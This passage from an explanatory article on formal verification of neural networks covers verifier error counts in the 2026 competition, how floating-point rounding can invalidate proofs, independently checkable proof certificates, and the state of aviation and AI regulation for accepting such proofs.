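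| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

The other five tools, including vibecheck, had no recorded errors.

The count combines false proofs with missing counterexamples. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. In an aircraft project, a false proof could get a dangerous network approved, which is worse than the time an engineer would waste on an invalid counterexample.

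A low count of wrong answers is also weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if it finds none. Its author calls those reports unsound. The organisers still accepted 204 of them, and only two of all the tool's answers counted as wrong. A tool that proves nothing can therefore look 99.6% reliable if most of the properties it accepts are true or nobody else refutes them.

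SoundnessBench addresses this weakness. It has 60 instances on two networks, and some contain deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods struggle to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of those instances is wrong, even if no other tool finds the counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so an authority would probably want its own secret set of instances. The benchmark built from logic puzzles also has known answers, with 50 true properties and 50 false ones.

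### A proof about the wrong arithmetic

Rounding makes it hard to decide what counts as a wrong answer. Suppose a network outputs its input x unchanged, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1. The claim is true, but earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so a tool might have received credit for x = 1.00005. A proof of the claim and a counterexample to it could then both count as correct.

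In 2026 the organisers required each counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. They ran each counterexample on a fixed version of standard software on an ordinary processor. If the output missed the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the software or hardware.

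A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how rounding can invalidate a correct proof:

r₁ = ReLU(x + 1)
r₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
y = r₁ − r₂

For every x of at least 1, exact arithmetic gives y = 2, so a verifier can prove that y is always at least 1.5. But this property can fail when the network runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can store only even numbers. If x is 256, the hardware rounds x + 1 = 257 to 256 but stores x − 1 = 255 exactly, so y is 1.

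AbsInt and Astrée's designers give a more extreme example in C, where the same calculation returns 134,217,728 when x has a 16-digit value and results are stored in single precision.

One remedy is to prove the property with room to spare. Let g(x) be the margin by which it holds in exact arithmetic, and let δ be a bound on how much rounding can change that margin. If

g(x) ≥ δ for all x in X,

the property also holds for the network as executed. In the example, rounding changes y by at most 1 for inputs between 1 and 256. A requirement that y be at least 0.5 has a margin of 1.5 and survives, while the requirement of 1.5 has a margin of only 0.5. The difficult part is finding a small enough δ for a deep network, especially if the order of additions can change between runs.

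Some verifiers already account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition with no recorded errors, describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't make that claim for its faster GPU mode.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof for a separate program to check. In the small network used earlier to explain branch and bound, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and splitting gives four cases, in which y equals x₁, x₂, −x₂ or −x₁. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, the verifier assumes y > 1.5 in each case and records the contradiction that follows. When y = x₁, for example, subtracting x₁ ≤ 1 from x₁ > 1.5 gives 0 > 0.5.

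For larger networks, each case comes with a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies the case's inequalities by them, adds up the results, and confirms that the sum is impossible. It also confirms that the cases cover every possibility. It needs no clever search and can use exact fractions, so it can be far smaller than the verifier. An authority could then focus on qualifying the checker, and a bug in the verifier would lead to a rejected proof instead of a false guarantee.

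The proof can be large, because a verifier that examined a million cases would have to record a million contradictions. And even a checked proof about exact arithmetic doesn't account for the rounding that happens when the network runs.

Ladner and colleagues cite work from 2022, 2025 and 2026 on such proofs, but the competition doesn't require them yet. The 2026 paper shares two authors with NeuralSAT, whose 94 recorded errors show why a checker would be useful.

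### Networks in aircraft

Even a perfect verifier would be hard to fit into DO-178C. A program that runs a network executes almost the same instructions for every input, so a few tests can cover all its code without showing that the parameters are right. Engineers also can't trace an individual parameter to a requirement the way they can trace a line of handwritten code.

Aircraft makers are interested anyway. Collins Aerospace contributed a competition benchmark of networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Some of the properties to be verified go beyond robustness, such as the requirement that the estimate fall in a specified range whenever certain sensor readings fall in a given range. In April 2023, Collins and EASA published a joint report on using formal methods to gain assurance about machine learning.

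Work on braking distance is closer to a decision that affects a flight. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban considers networks that replace a slower calculation and help warn pilots that a plane may run off the end of the runway. The networks take as inputs the plane's weight and speed, the temperature, the altitude, the wind and the runway's slope.

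Urban's toy version has 12 hidden neurons and a runway length of 2,500. The aim is to prove that the network always approves the landing within a given range of conditions. Interval analysis raises a false alarm because it allows braking distances of up to about 5,586. More than half of this comes from one neuron in the last hidden layer. That neuron could reach its interval bound only if one of its inputs were at its maximum while another was at zero. But both inputs depend on the same three earlier neurons with positive weights, so they reach their maximums together. Without that neuron's contribution, the interval bound would be about 2,401 and the proof would succeed. Urban next uses a domain that keeps formulas, so it can track this kind of relationship.

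This work is still research, and no authority seems to have given certification credit for such a proof.

The rules are also unfinished. EASA's guidance from March 2024 covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and invited comments. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing and approving aviation systems that use AI. It was still a draft in late 2025, after more than six years of work, even though the industry has decades of experience in certifying software.

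### Who would accept a proof about a language model?

EASA withholds approval of an aircraft until its developer supplies evidence in an agreed form. No authority seems to do the same for general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. But it has no counterpart to DO-333 that sets out when a proof could replace some of those tests.

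The clearest sign of change would be a first certification credit, in which a regulator lets a developer skip a required test because of a proof. Before that, a standards body would have to publish the objectives a proof can meet, and someone would have to qualify verifiers, preferably with hidden test cases like those in SoundnessBench. Companies describing their models as "formally verified" without naming the property or the tool version would not be a sign of a standard.

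Regulators might first give credit for a proof about a narrow legal duty. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and some of the safeNLP benchmark's properties concern a small classifier that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a chatbot. A developer could prove that the classifier recognises every point in a defined region around such questions, and connect it to ordinary code that gives a fixed, truthful answer. A regulator could accept the proof in place of some tests and still require tests of the rest of the system.
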